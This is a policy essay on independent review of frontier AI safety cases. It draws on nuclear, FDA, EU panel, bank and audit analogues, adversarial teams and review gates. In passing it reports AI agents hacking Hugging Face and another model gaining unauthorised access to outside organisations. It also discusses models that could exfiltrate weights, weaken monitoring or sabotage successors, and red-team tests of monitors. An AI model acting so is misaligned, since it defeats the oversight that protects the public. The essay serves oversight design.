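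Bowen and colleagues estimate that the committee's reviews took 3% to 11% of total licensing time. For the eight combined construction and operating licences since 2000, its report came an average of 2.5 months after the staff's draft evaluation, in a process that averaged 85 months. Dividing the committee's budget by its number of reports gives $183,000 to $245,000 per report, excluding preparation time for companies and NRC staff, which may cost as much again. Meserve used to chair the NRC, so he is not a neutral judge of its procedures, but the dates come from public records.

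The percentage is low partly because the rest of nuclear licensing is so slow. If the rest of an AI review took six weeks, a panel that took another 2.5 months would account for almost two-thirds of the total time.

### The 2025 order and the committee's remit

In May 2025 an executive order required the NRC to cut the personnel and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. It also required the committee's reviews of permits and licences to focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (Federal Register, 2025). The NRC interprets the legal minimum as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards, according to its page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The commissioners can refer other work to the committee.

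Focusing on novelty is sensible because a panel of senior experts adds little to the review of a tenth copy of a familiar reactor. The committee had already begun to spend less time on familiar cases. After reviewing eight licence renewal applications, it dropped one round of meetings and shortened another, which cut the time applicants and staff spent with it by two-thirds.

The cut in personnel is harder to defend. Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had recruited members to deal with new reactor designs and would now have to shed some. Many of the proposed reactors are cooled by sodium, helium or molten salt instead of water, and the NRC's own staff have the least experience with these designs.

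The order also doesn't specify who decides what counts as novel. A 2024 bill and a later discussion draft in Congress would have let the NRC decide. Bowen and colleagues would give the decision to the committee, because the commissioners have less technical expertise and would probably take advice from staff who might not want their analysis examined. They also worry about political pressure on the commissioners. The Trump administration fired one commissioner without cause, and one of its staffers reportedly told the NRC to "rubber stamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already licensed. The NRC's chair confirmed the remark but said he had pushed back.

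The committee has kept its core work because the 1957 law still requires it to review every new power reactor. An AI regulator could create a panel on its own authority, but a later government could abolish it just as easily.

### How often the FDA overrules its committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has permanent advisory committees whose members vote, so researchers can measure how often the agency takes their advice. The FDA chooses which products to send to a committee and writes the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* explains that the agency's leaders make the final decision.

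C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues compared committee votes on prescription drugs with the FDA's later decisions in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023). They examined 409 meetings between 2010 and 2021 and found that 88% of the FDA's actions matched the committee's vote. The FDA followed 97% of votes in favour of approving a new drug, but only 67% of votes against.

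On those figures the FDA looks more lenient than its advisers, but an earlier study by Audrey Zhang and colleagues, covering 2008 to 2015, found the agency more conservative than its committees overall. The FDA made a more restrictive decision than the committee had recommended in 23% of cases with a favourable recommendation, and a less restrictive one in 19% of cases, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019). The two studies may have classified decisions differently. For example, if the FDA approved a drug for fewer patients than the committee recommended, one study might count that as a stricter decision and the other as a match.

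FDA approvals against an advisory committee's advice attract the most attention but are uncommon. They happened about once a year between 2010 and 2021, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports a count by the bank Jefferies, which found that the FDA went against three of seven votes that year, approving two products the committees had opposed and rejecting one they had supported. Seven votes are too few to show a trend.

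The more worrying change is that the FDA has largely stopped consulting its committees on new drugs. It consulted one on 55% of the new drugs it approved in 2010, but on only 6% in 2021. The 88% agreement rate covers only the cases the FDA chose to send, so an agency could achieve a very high rate by not sending the panel its doubtful decisions.

It also matters who chooses the questions a panel answers. In November 2020, an FDA committee voted heavily against the evidence for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug. The FDA approved it seven months later through a route that accepts indirect evidence of benefit. Several members resigned, and some complained that the FDA had led them to believe it would not rely on that kind of evidence.

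The same could happen with the biology case described earlier, in which too few novices finished the trial to show whether the model helps them. If a regulator asked a panel whether the trial had found a significant increase in risk, the panel would have to say no, which sounds like a reason to release the model. If the regulator asked whether the trial could have ruled out a dangerous increase, the panel would also have to say no, but that sounds like a reason to wait. A panel should therefore be able to rewrite the question it is given.

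### Members' financial ties

Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant link between panel members' conflicts of interest and whether the FDA departed from their advice. This is only mildly reassuring, because the conflicts could still have affected the members' votes.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter tested this more directly in a 2014 analysis of nearly 1,400 FDA committee members who voted between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company behind the product were more likely to vote for it, while members with ties to both that company and its competitors showed no such bias. People with links to one company may have already favoured its products, so the money did not necessarily change their minds.

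For AI, this suggests that an expert who consults for a single developer is a bigger worry than one who has worked with several. A rule excluding both would be easier to enforce, but the regulator would lose many of the people who have seen how frontier models are built and tested.

### The EU's scientific panel

The closest AI equivalent is the scientific panel that advises the European Union's AI Office. The European Commission appointed its 60 members, the most the rules allow, on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of them to be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any of those countries.

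During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish declarations of their interests. The rules do not exclude former employees, and they don't clearly cover a contract between a developer and a member's employer. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists among the members Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, a group that has tested OpenAI's models. A panel of people who had never dealt with a developer would probably be much weaker, but a member whose colleagues depend on a developer for work may find it awkward to object.

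The panel's main formal power is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office. It can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The steps are as follows:

- Any members can start preparing an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask.
- A majority of the whole panel, which means 31 of the 60 members, must vote for it.
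- The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or ask the developer for changes. The two weeks begin only when the office has all the information it wants.
- If the office decides to do none of these things, it closes the alert.

The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer if a third of the panel's members agree. The AI Office can refuse the request. If it accepts, only the member leading the task and two contributors may see the documents, so at least 28 of the 31 members needed to issue an alert might have to vote on evidence they have not read. Limiting access protects trade secrets, but it makes a majority harder to obtain when a case depends on confidential evidence.

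The pay rules also discourage alerts. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. A busy academic could spend weeks unpaid on an alert that the office then closes.

The panel has probably not issued an alert yet. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before August 2026, while the AI Office still lacked full investigative powers. But the Commission appointed the members only two months before that year ended. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, mentions no alert.

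The panel has been useful in a less formal way. It held a special meeting on 9 October, after OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office judged insufficient. Panel members then contributed questions to the office's formal requests for information. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, and about what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

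An alert would have added little here because the office was already investigating. The power to issue alerts will matter more if the panel sees a danger that the office would prefer not to investigate. Even then, the office only has to consider the alert, and the regulation does not require it to publish its reasons for closing one.

### The FRONTIER bill's panels

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act bill would give expert panels a much smaller role. The Under Secretary would set up procedures for forming panels on one or more specific catastrophic risks, which would advise on granting and revoking IVO licences. The panels would have no role in reviewing a developer's safety case. The clause does not set their size, terms or conflict-of-interest rules, or require them to publish their advice.

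A panel on biological weapons could still help by telling the Under Secretary that an applicant's plan relies on novice trials too small to detect dangerous help from a model. That could stop the applicant from repeating the mistake with every client. But if a licensed assessor with a sound plan later misjudged a particular model, the panel would probably hear of it only when the Under Secretary was considering revoking the licence.

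### Could a panel keep up with frontier AI?

Part-time membership seriously limits how many safety cases a panel can review. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took six people roughly 13 working days each. If 15 members each spent the ACRS limit of 130 days a year entirely on reviews, they could complete about 25 of that size. If only six of them knew enough about deceptive behaviour in AI models to review cases on that subject, they could complete about ten a year. Meetings and preparation would reduce both numbers. A panel of 60 would have more working days available, but most of its members would know little about any one case.

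Scheduled meetings add to the delay. The EU panel first met in person almost six months after its appointment, and its November agenda was still to define the scope of its initial work on evaluations and the main types of risk. Some of that delay comes from starting a new body, and the Commission can call special meetings, as it did in October. A standing subcommittee for each major risk could respond faster than a full panel, although fewer people would support its conclusions.

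A less obvious problem is that panels rely on staff. The reactor committee can concentrate on the big questions because NRC staff have already written hundreds of pages of analysis when it starts. An AI panel that received only the developer's safety case would have to do the detailed checking itself or trust the developer. If it also received a staff paper, it might miss whatever the staff missed. It would help if the panel followed ONR's advice to inspectors and listed what a good submission would contain before reading the actual one.

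A standing panel gives the regulator reviewers whose objections are hard to dismiss. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the world, sits on the EU panel, and a developer would struggle to claim that he had misunderstood the technology. A long-serving panel also remembers what a developer promised last time, as the reactor committee did with NuScale.

Publishing the panel's reasons would help other developers and assessors learn from each case, but explaining exactly how a model's biological safeguards fail could also help an attacker. The reactor committee's mix of open and closed sessions is a reasonable compromise. The AI panel could publish its conclusion and the general weakness it found, but keep the method of attack secret.

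A regulator could also save the panel for arguments that nobody has reviewed before. When several reactor applications use the same design, NRC rules limit the committee's review to what is specific to each one. An AI panel might examine a developer's first argument that safeguards can contain a model it admits is dangerous, and leave later uses of that argument to full-time staff. The comparison is imperfect because reactors of the same design don't become more powerful, while each new model may be capable enough to defeat safeguards that contained its predecessor. The panel would therefore need the right to reopen an argument it had accepted, without waiting for the regulator to ask.

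## Rotating adversarial teams and the written case against safety

An adversarial team is assigned to show that a safety case is wrong. It assumes that the developer's argument fails somewhere and keeps looking for the flaw, whereas government examiners, licensed assessors and expert panels ask whether the argument is good enough and can reasonably stop once it seems to be. Members of a rotating team change over time or move between developers, so that nobody grows too comfortable with one company.

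Barrett and colleagues compare the arrangement to a criminal trial. A defence lawyer can argue one side as strongly as possible with little harm because a prosecutor argues the other. A developer writing a safety case also argues for a conclusion, and may, for example, choose test tasks that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability. Opponents with the opposite bias should correct much of this. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the case be attacked first by its writers, then by uninvolved colleagues, and finally by outsiders. They cite a missile defence system that outside reviewers found could launch a missile by accident.

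The comparison is weak in one respect because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. An adversarial team that saw only the safety case would be like a prosecutor who had to rely on the defence's documents. The team needs at least the access that the FRONTIER bill would give a licensed assessor.

### Finding and ranking the doubts

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. In an example from *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), the operator claims that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that the drone may meet unexpected turbulence higher up.

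The team starts by listing the claims, including any that the developer relies on without stating. In the fragment of a cyberattack safety case that Barrett and colleagues used to calculate confidence, the developer can't test its model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so it argues that it would notice a new kind and take the model offline within seven days. That argument depends on three smaller claims: monitoring will detect the attack within a day, staff will revise the safety case within another five days, and the company will take the model offline within one more day.

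Next, the team writes down possible defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts them by what they attack:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false. Victims sometimes keep serious attacks secret, so the company may not learn of one within a day.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. The company may have passed a shutdown drill, but a drill doesn't cost it any revenue.
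- An undercutting defeater finds a gap in the reasoning. The company could meet every deadline and still be too late, because the damage might be over in hours.

The team probably can't investigate everything, so it ranks the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues would start with those that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the largest changes to the system or the case. They give each remaining defeater a score, which with equal weights is:

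score = (probability + impact) / effort

Probability is the chance that the defeater is right. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the team ruled the defeater out. In the illustration, the doubt about monitoring has a probability of 0.75 and an effort of 0.6, and ruling it out would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%. This doubt scores 1.38, while the doubt about whether the company would shut the model down scores 0.85, so the team would look into monitoring first.

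This formula suits a developer that wants to repair its case efficiently, but I would not hand it unchanged to an adversarial team.

It measures how much confidence would rise if a doubt turned out to be wrong, whereas an opponent should care more about how bad the consequences would be if the doubt were right. It also gives expensive investigations lower priority, even though the developer has probably already done the cheap ones.

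The probabilities are another difficulty. Barrett and colleagues estimated them for eight defeaters by asking 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to play different experts. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%, which is too narrow a range to help much with ranking the defeaters. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

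The team then tests each defeater. It could check how long past victims took to disclose attacks, or ask for an unannounced shutdown drill and find out who has the authority to order a real one. To test the gap in the reasoning, it could look at past incidents. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty 2024 update after 78 minutes, too late to prevent the crashes. That was an accident, but an attack that spread as quickly would make a seven-day limit almost irrelevant. None of this requires the team to devise an attack.

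### The risk case

A list of doubts shows where a safety case is weak, but a system with a weak safety case may still be harmless. So the team also writes a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous. In the cyberattack example, the team might argue that a new kind of attack could do most of its damage within hours, that the company would probably find out too late, and that the company would have strong commercial reasons to delay a shutdown. The team would attach evidence for each step and say what would change its mind.

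*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to frontier AI by recommending that regulators review a risk case alongside each safety case, which would effectively put the AI system "on trial". Charles Haddon-Cave had already used the term "risk case" after the Nimrod disaster, when he suggested that risk cases should replace safety cases so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a general method for building safety cases, also called for systematically searching for defeaters and constructing counter-cases.

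Clymer and colleagues keep both the safety case and the risk case because, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued, reviewers may not notice the hazards that a safety case omits. They want several rounds of reply and an in-person discussion. They also want regulators to fund the opposing experts, so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

The opposing team may be unable to match the effort of a developer with hundreds of staff, but its task is easier because it only has to refute one claim that the safety case depends on. A regulator should therefore be able to reject a safety case even if the risk case is unconvincing. It should also not treat a failed risk case as proof of safety, since the team may have run out of time.

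### Mock attacks on American nuclear plants

The NRC has tested the guards at nuclear power plants with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, since 1991. Before September 2001, each plant had one about every eight years, and the attackers often included the plant's own security officers. The U.S. Code (2014) now requires exercises at least every three years and requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

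Inspectors first spend a week at the plant studying its defences and writing attack scenarios. The mock attackers then get two weeks to plan and rehearse, while the plant can challenge anything it considers unrealistic. In the exercise, guards and attackers use blank-firing weapons and laser equipment. The guards lose if the attackers "destroy" a complete set of equipment whose loss would probably seriously damage the reactor core or its spent fuel. The attackers travel from plant to plant, so the guards don't face the same colleagues every time.

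The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* counts 33 exercises in 2025, including some at a nuclear fuel facility. The guards' performance was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. A success rate of 91% could mean that the guards are good or that the attackers are too weak. But the NRC's staff find that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in the security plans. This is a good reason to let an adversarial AI team test safeguards as well as read about them.

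The programme's best-known conflict of interest arose in 2004, when the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply and manage the attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of the country's nuclear plants. The watchdog group POGO called this a "blatant conflict of interest" in a letter to the NRC's chairman.

Earlier that year, the Department of Energy's inspector general had reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, where Wackenhut provided security, had seen computer simulations of the attacks before a 2003 test. An AI developer that obtained an adversarial team's test tasks in advance would have a similar advantage.

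The NRC let Wackenhut continue but, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, required it to keep the attackers separate from the guards and barred attackers from exercises at their home plants. NRC staff also designed the exercises and judged the results. These measures dealt with attackers' loyalty to their colleagues, but the company still benefited if its guards looked good at any plant. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it hired a team from a company that sells safeguards to developers.

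The NRC will stop running the exercises after the current three-year cycle and will instead observe one that the plant conducts, according to its *Staff Requirements* (2026). The commissioners gave up more control than their staff had proposed. In February, the staff recommended that the NRC keep running exercises but let plants help write the scenarios.

Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that operators' knowledge of their own plants would make the scenarios more realistic. Edwin Lyman, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), predicted a "stage-managed event". Groom is probably right about the operators' knowledge, but Lyman has the stronger argument. According to the NRC's staff, the main protections against conflicts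 of interest are independent attackers, standard equipment and NRC-written scenarios, and none of them applies when the agency observes a plant's own exercise.

The NRC will also stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective". Its *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) blames these labels for a "win or lose" mindset and for disputes over planning. Dropping them may help guards learn from mistakes, but it will make it harder for Congress to tell how often the defences fail.

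### Threat-led testing of banks

Financial regulators use adversarial teams to test banks' computer security. In a threat-led test, specialists study who might attack a particular bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems, and only a few people at the bank know about the test.

The Bank of England launched Britain's scheme, CBEST, in 2014. Regulators decide which firms should take part, and each firm hires accredited outside companies to gather the intelligence and carry out the attack. The firm then agrees with its regulator on a plan to fix the weaknesses.

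The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests compulsory for more important financial firms in January 2025. Austria's Financial Market Authority (FMA) expects one every three years, according to FMA's *DORA*. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, much longer than a mock assault on a nuclear plant.

DORA lets some firms use their own employees as testers, but every third test must use outside testers (text reproduced by Springlex, 2022). A firm that tests every three years could therefore go nine years between tests by outsiders. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outside testers. Even when the testers are employees, the supervisor must approve them and the firm must get its threat intelligence from outside (recital 61, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

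Having outsiders supply the threat intelligence is a clever compromise. A bank's own testers may know its systems better than any outsider, but they don't decide which attackers to imitate. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer's staff run some tests while outsiders choose which claims to attack. But nine years between outside tests is far too long for frontier models, and DORA's rule on alternating testers does not stop a bank from hiring the same outside company each time.

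After a test, the authorities give the bank an attestation that it met the requirements for testing. The attestation doesn't certify that the bank kept the attackers out, and the bank has to send its supervisor the main findings and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The bank therefore has less reason to dispute whether the attackers succeeded.

### Experiments on assigned opposition

Experiments suggest that giving someone the job of disagreeing can improve decisions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled studies in which people made decisions with the help of an expert's recommendation. On average, they did better when they also received a devil's advocate's critique.

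Sincere disagreement seems to work better still. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. In a related study, devil's advocacy tended to make people think of more reasons for the view they already held, perhaps because they didn't take the criticism seriously.

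These were short experiments on people with little at stake, so they are only a rough guide to a months-long dispute between professionals. Still, they suggest that a regulator should choose team members who actually doubt the argument. It could ask a pool of experts to read a summary of the safety case and appoint some of those who find it least convincing. These members may exaggerate, but the developer can answer them.

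One team is also unlikely to find everything. In a 2006 paper, William Greenwell and colleagues looked for fallacies in three real safety arguments. They found several kinds, but readers did not always spot the same ones. The exercise was small and looked only for flaws in reasoning, not false evidence.

The regulator can use such disagreement to estimate how many flaws have been missed, by having two teams work separately on part of a case. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. Suppose the first team finds 12 valid flaws, the second finds 10, and four appear on both lists. The second team has found a third of the first team's flaws. If its 10 flaws are also a third of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 18 between them, so they have missed about 12. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss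 the hard ones.

### What rotation gains and loses

A team that spends years with one developer learns where to look for flaws, but it runs the same risk of capture as a resident examiner. It may stop questioning an assumption it accepted two models ago. New members have no earlier judgement to defend. People who move between developers can also check whether a flaw they found at one company exists at another, though this makes it harder to protect trade secrets.

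Research on financial auditors gives some idea of the trade-off. Clive Lennox and colleagues (2014) studied Chinese companies whose audit partner, the person leading the audit, had to step down after a fixed term. Auditors required more corrections to the accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner presumably looked at the accounts afresh, and the old one may have been more careful because a successor would soon see the work.

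Replacing the entire audit firm looks less attractive. Italy has long required listed companies to change audit firms periodically, and Mara Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of accounts there was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting by American companies was more likely during an auditor's first three years. The American result is harder to interpret because companies with something to hide may be more likely to change auditors.

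For frontier AI, three years of weaker review could cover several generations of models. Replacing members gradually would be better. If a team of six replaced two members each year, everyone would serve three years, and four of the six would always have at least a year's experience. The team would also need to leave its successors a record of which objections it dropped and why. Gohar and colleagues note that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones.

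### Deciding which objections matter

Developers can fairly object that a determined adversarial team will always find something, because no safety case for a frontier model is perfect. A team whose job is to find flaws also has little reason to admit that the remaining ones are trivial. Under the strict method that Barrett and colleagues follow, a claim with any unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. One frivolous objection could then hold up a release. The regulator therefore needs a materiality rule to separate objections that could change the decision from those that could not.

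When the risk is catastrophic, an objection can be too important to ignore even if it is unlikely to be right. Take the limit of one in ten million a year that Buhl and colleagues sketched. Suppose an objection has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, but would mean that the yearly risk was one in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives one in ten million, so this objection alone would use up the whole limit.

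The NRC has a more practical answer for nuclear security. It defines a "design basis threat", which sets out the attackers that a plant must defeat, including their numbers, weapons and tactics. Mock attackers therefore can't win by using a larger force than the definition allows. An AI regulator could likewise specify the kinds of misuse and failure that a safety case must withstand, such as misuse by a novice with a certain budget and the best tools available at the time. It would have to revise the definition often, because those tools keep improving.

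Within that scope, the team should have to explain each objection before the developer has to answer it. Gohar and colleagues would record the reason for each objection, which they call a defeater, along with its assumptions, the conditions in which it applies and how serious it is, partly to deter frivolous challenges. An objection would be material if it came with some evidence and if, supposing it were true, the case could no longer show acceptable risk. The team would not have to prove the objection, since the burden of proof stays with the developer. Someone independent of both sides would have to rule on disputed objections.

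A materiality rule can also be too lenient. Before the 2026 changes, when a plant's guards failed to stop the mock attackers, the NRC issued a finding of "very low" safety significance. The plant had to correct the weakness, but a reader who saw only the label might have missed that the defence had failed.

Industry will also try to influence the definition of the threat. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office found that the way the NRC consulted the industry on the design basis threat created at least the appearance of industry influence. NRC staff now plan to limit how many features of the defined threat a single exercise can combine. They would use a scoring method that the industry is developing, which they will evaluate before adopting. An AI regulator should consult developers about which attacks are realistic but write the definition itself.

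## Where review gates could sit between training and release

A regulator could review a safety case at seven points in a frontier model's life: before a large training run, at checkpoints during it, before the developer's own staff use the model, before limited release, before general release, before the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and after a substantial modification. A point is a review gate if the developer may not continue until the review ends in its favour.

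An early gate can prevent more kinds of harm than a late one, but its reviewers have much less evidence because nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. Nuclear regulators, who call their gates hold points, have long dealt with a milder version of this problem.

### How a nuclear safety case grows

Hinkley Point C, in south-west England, will have two reactors of a French design called the EPR. ONR spent about five years assessing the design and accepted it in December 2012. This kind of assessment is voluntary and isn't tied to a particular site, so it doesn't authorise anyone to start building. A company also needs a site licence, which depends on the location and the company's competence to run a nuclear plant. ONR granted the Hinkley licence a few weeks before it accepted the design.

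Even then the company could not build everything at once, because ONR can specify stages of construction and commissioning that an operator may not begin without its consent. At Hinkley, ONR consented to the first concrete for a safety-related structure in 2017 and to the base of the first reactor building in 2018. The operator will have to test the finished plant without fuel, and will need ONR's permission again before loading fuel and starting a chain reaction.

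The safety case develops at each stage. For example, the company may claim that emergency pumps will keep the core cool if a pipe breaks. During the design assessment, the evidence is mostly calculations and experience with similar pumps. Before construction, the company adds detailed drawings and the specification that the supplier must meet. By the time it wants to load fuel, engineers have measured the flow through the installed pumps. The main claim also changes, from "a reactor of this design could be safe" to "this reactor, as built, is ready for fuel". At each stage, ONR only has to be confident enough to allow the next one.

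Hold points don't remove the pressure to accept what a company has already built. In 2015 the French nuclear regulator announced that steel in the top and bottom of the reactor vessel at Flamanville, another EPR, contained too much carbon, which can make steel less tough. The operator, EDF, had installed the vessel the year before. In 2018 the regulator let EDF use it, with extra inspections and a replacement lid to follow. That may well have been the right engineering judgement, but rejecting the parts would have been much easier before EDF installed them.

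The comparison with AI fails at an early stage. Engineers know a reactor's maximum power before they start building it. An AI developer can forecast roughly how well a model will predict text, but not whether it will be able to break into a bank's network. Developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes long after.

A reactor can't melt down without fuel, so the operator can finish building it and test most of it before there is a serious nuclear hazard. But a dangerous AI model is a hazard as soon as training produces it, and even testing it carries risk, as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face showed.

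### Before and during a training run

Before training, a developer can claim that if the model turns out as capable as the highest reasonable forecast, the developer will notice in time, keep the weights secure and prevent the model from acting outside its test environment. It can't yet honestly claim that the finished model will be safe to release. The evidence for the first claim would be forecasts from smaller training runs, results from the previous model, an outside test of the developer's security, and a plan for the evaluations to come.

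This gate mainly guards against theft of the weights and accidents in testing. A gate before internal deployment would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, but this one could have helped if reviewers had asked how the test environment would contain a model better at hacking than its predecessor.

Delay can cost a developer less than the full rent on its chips, because the developer can use them for smaller experiments or for serving customers while it waits. If it has rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, the rent for a six-week wait is about $200 million.

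Anthropic recently imposed such a delay on itself. It postponed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company move staff into security and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January, but only the company decides whether they are good enough.

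Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that the delay will slow AI down much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he describes his group's model, which predicts that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. His criticism of the delay as a way to slow progress is fair, but it also suggests that a developer could wait six weeks at a review gate without losing much research.

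During training, reviewers can examine checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. A checkpoint gate resembles the way operators raise a new reactor's power in steps. The developer would claim that the model's abilities are still within the forecast and that existing security is good enough until the next checkpoint. If the model is already better at hacking than its developer expected it to be at the end of training, reviewers could require tighter containment before training continues.

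Tests of early checkpoints can understate a model's abilities. Developers normally follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks and can greatly improve its coding and tool use. A tester who asks a raw checkpoint to find a software flaw may conclude that it can't, when a few days of further training would show that it can. Reviewers therefore need to test a version that has had some of this later training.

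Stopping the training run at every checkpoint would be expensive and mostly unnecessary. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer keep training while testers work on a copy of the checkpoint. The reason given is that developers would set aside fewer checkpoints for testing if each one stopped the run. The developer first sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. If someone later alters the weights, the hash no longer matches, so the auditor can tell whether the copy in use is the one tested.

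A regulator could still reserve the power to stop a run if a checkpoint greatly exceeds its forecast. Without that power, reviewers could only describe a growing danger while training continued.

### Before the developer's own staff use the model

A company may give a model more power than any customer could. The model might write code for the company's security systems, run experiments on its computers and help train its successor months before the public hears of it. A model with goals its developer did not intend could copy its own weights elsewhere, weaken the monitoring or tamper with its successor's training. Many protections against misuse, such as account bans, don't address this danger.

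By this stage the developer has a finished or nearly finished model, so it can replace forecasts with test results. It might still be able to argue that the model is incapable of sabotage (an inability case), but as models improve it will more often need to rely on its safeguards (a control case). To test a control case, an adversarial team could use the model to write subtly harmful code, then count how often the developer's monitoring misses it.

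The model still has no record of ordinary use. A regulator could let a small group of staff use it for limited tasks, and allow wider use after examining the logs. This is probably the closest an AI developer can come to nuclear commissioning.

Delay at this gate slows the company's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. If a model were delayed, the company would lose only part of that gain, because staff could keep using the previous one. But rival companies may not be waiting, which is the main reason to impose the gate by law.

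Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, now favours something close to that. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles, including outside testing and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. In the passages that Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either step, as well as commercial release, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.

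Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, it restricts research aimed at making later models more capable but exempts safety and security work. The exemption makes sense, since a new model may be the best tool for finding its own flaws. But it needs oversight, because an engineer who asks the model to fix a fault in the training software may be making the next model safer, more capable or both.

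A waiting period is weaker than a gate because it ends on a set date whatever the testers have found. The annawang proposal is for a waiting period. A developer could use a new checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after filing its hash. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example to counter a model already causing damage, but would not have to approve the checkpoint at the end of a normal wait, as a gate would require.

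The wait has some value even without a review. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would postpone it by about two weeks. These estimates are very uncertain, but each day of waiting could plausibly delay full automation by about a day.

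elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider two related rules. Under a lag, companies could do AI research only with models at least a set number of months old, or no more capable than those models. Under a freeze, they could not use any model above a fixed level of capability for it. The comparison slightly favours a third approach, a cap on the share of computing that a company spends on making AI more capable, though it would ideally combine the cap with a lag or freeze. A cap avoids asking anyone to judge whether a model is safe. For the same reason it can't stop a company from giving a particular dangerous model access to its most sensitive systems, so it would not replace this gate.

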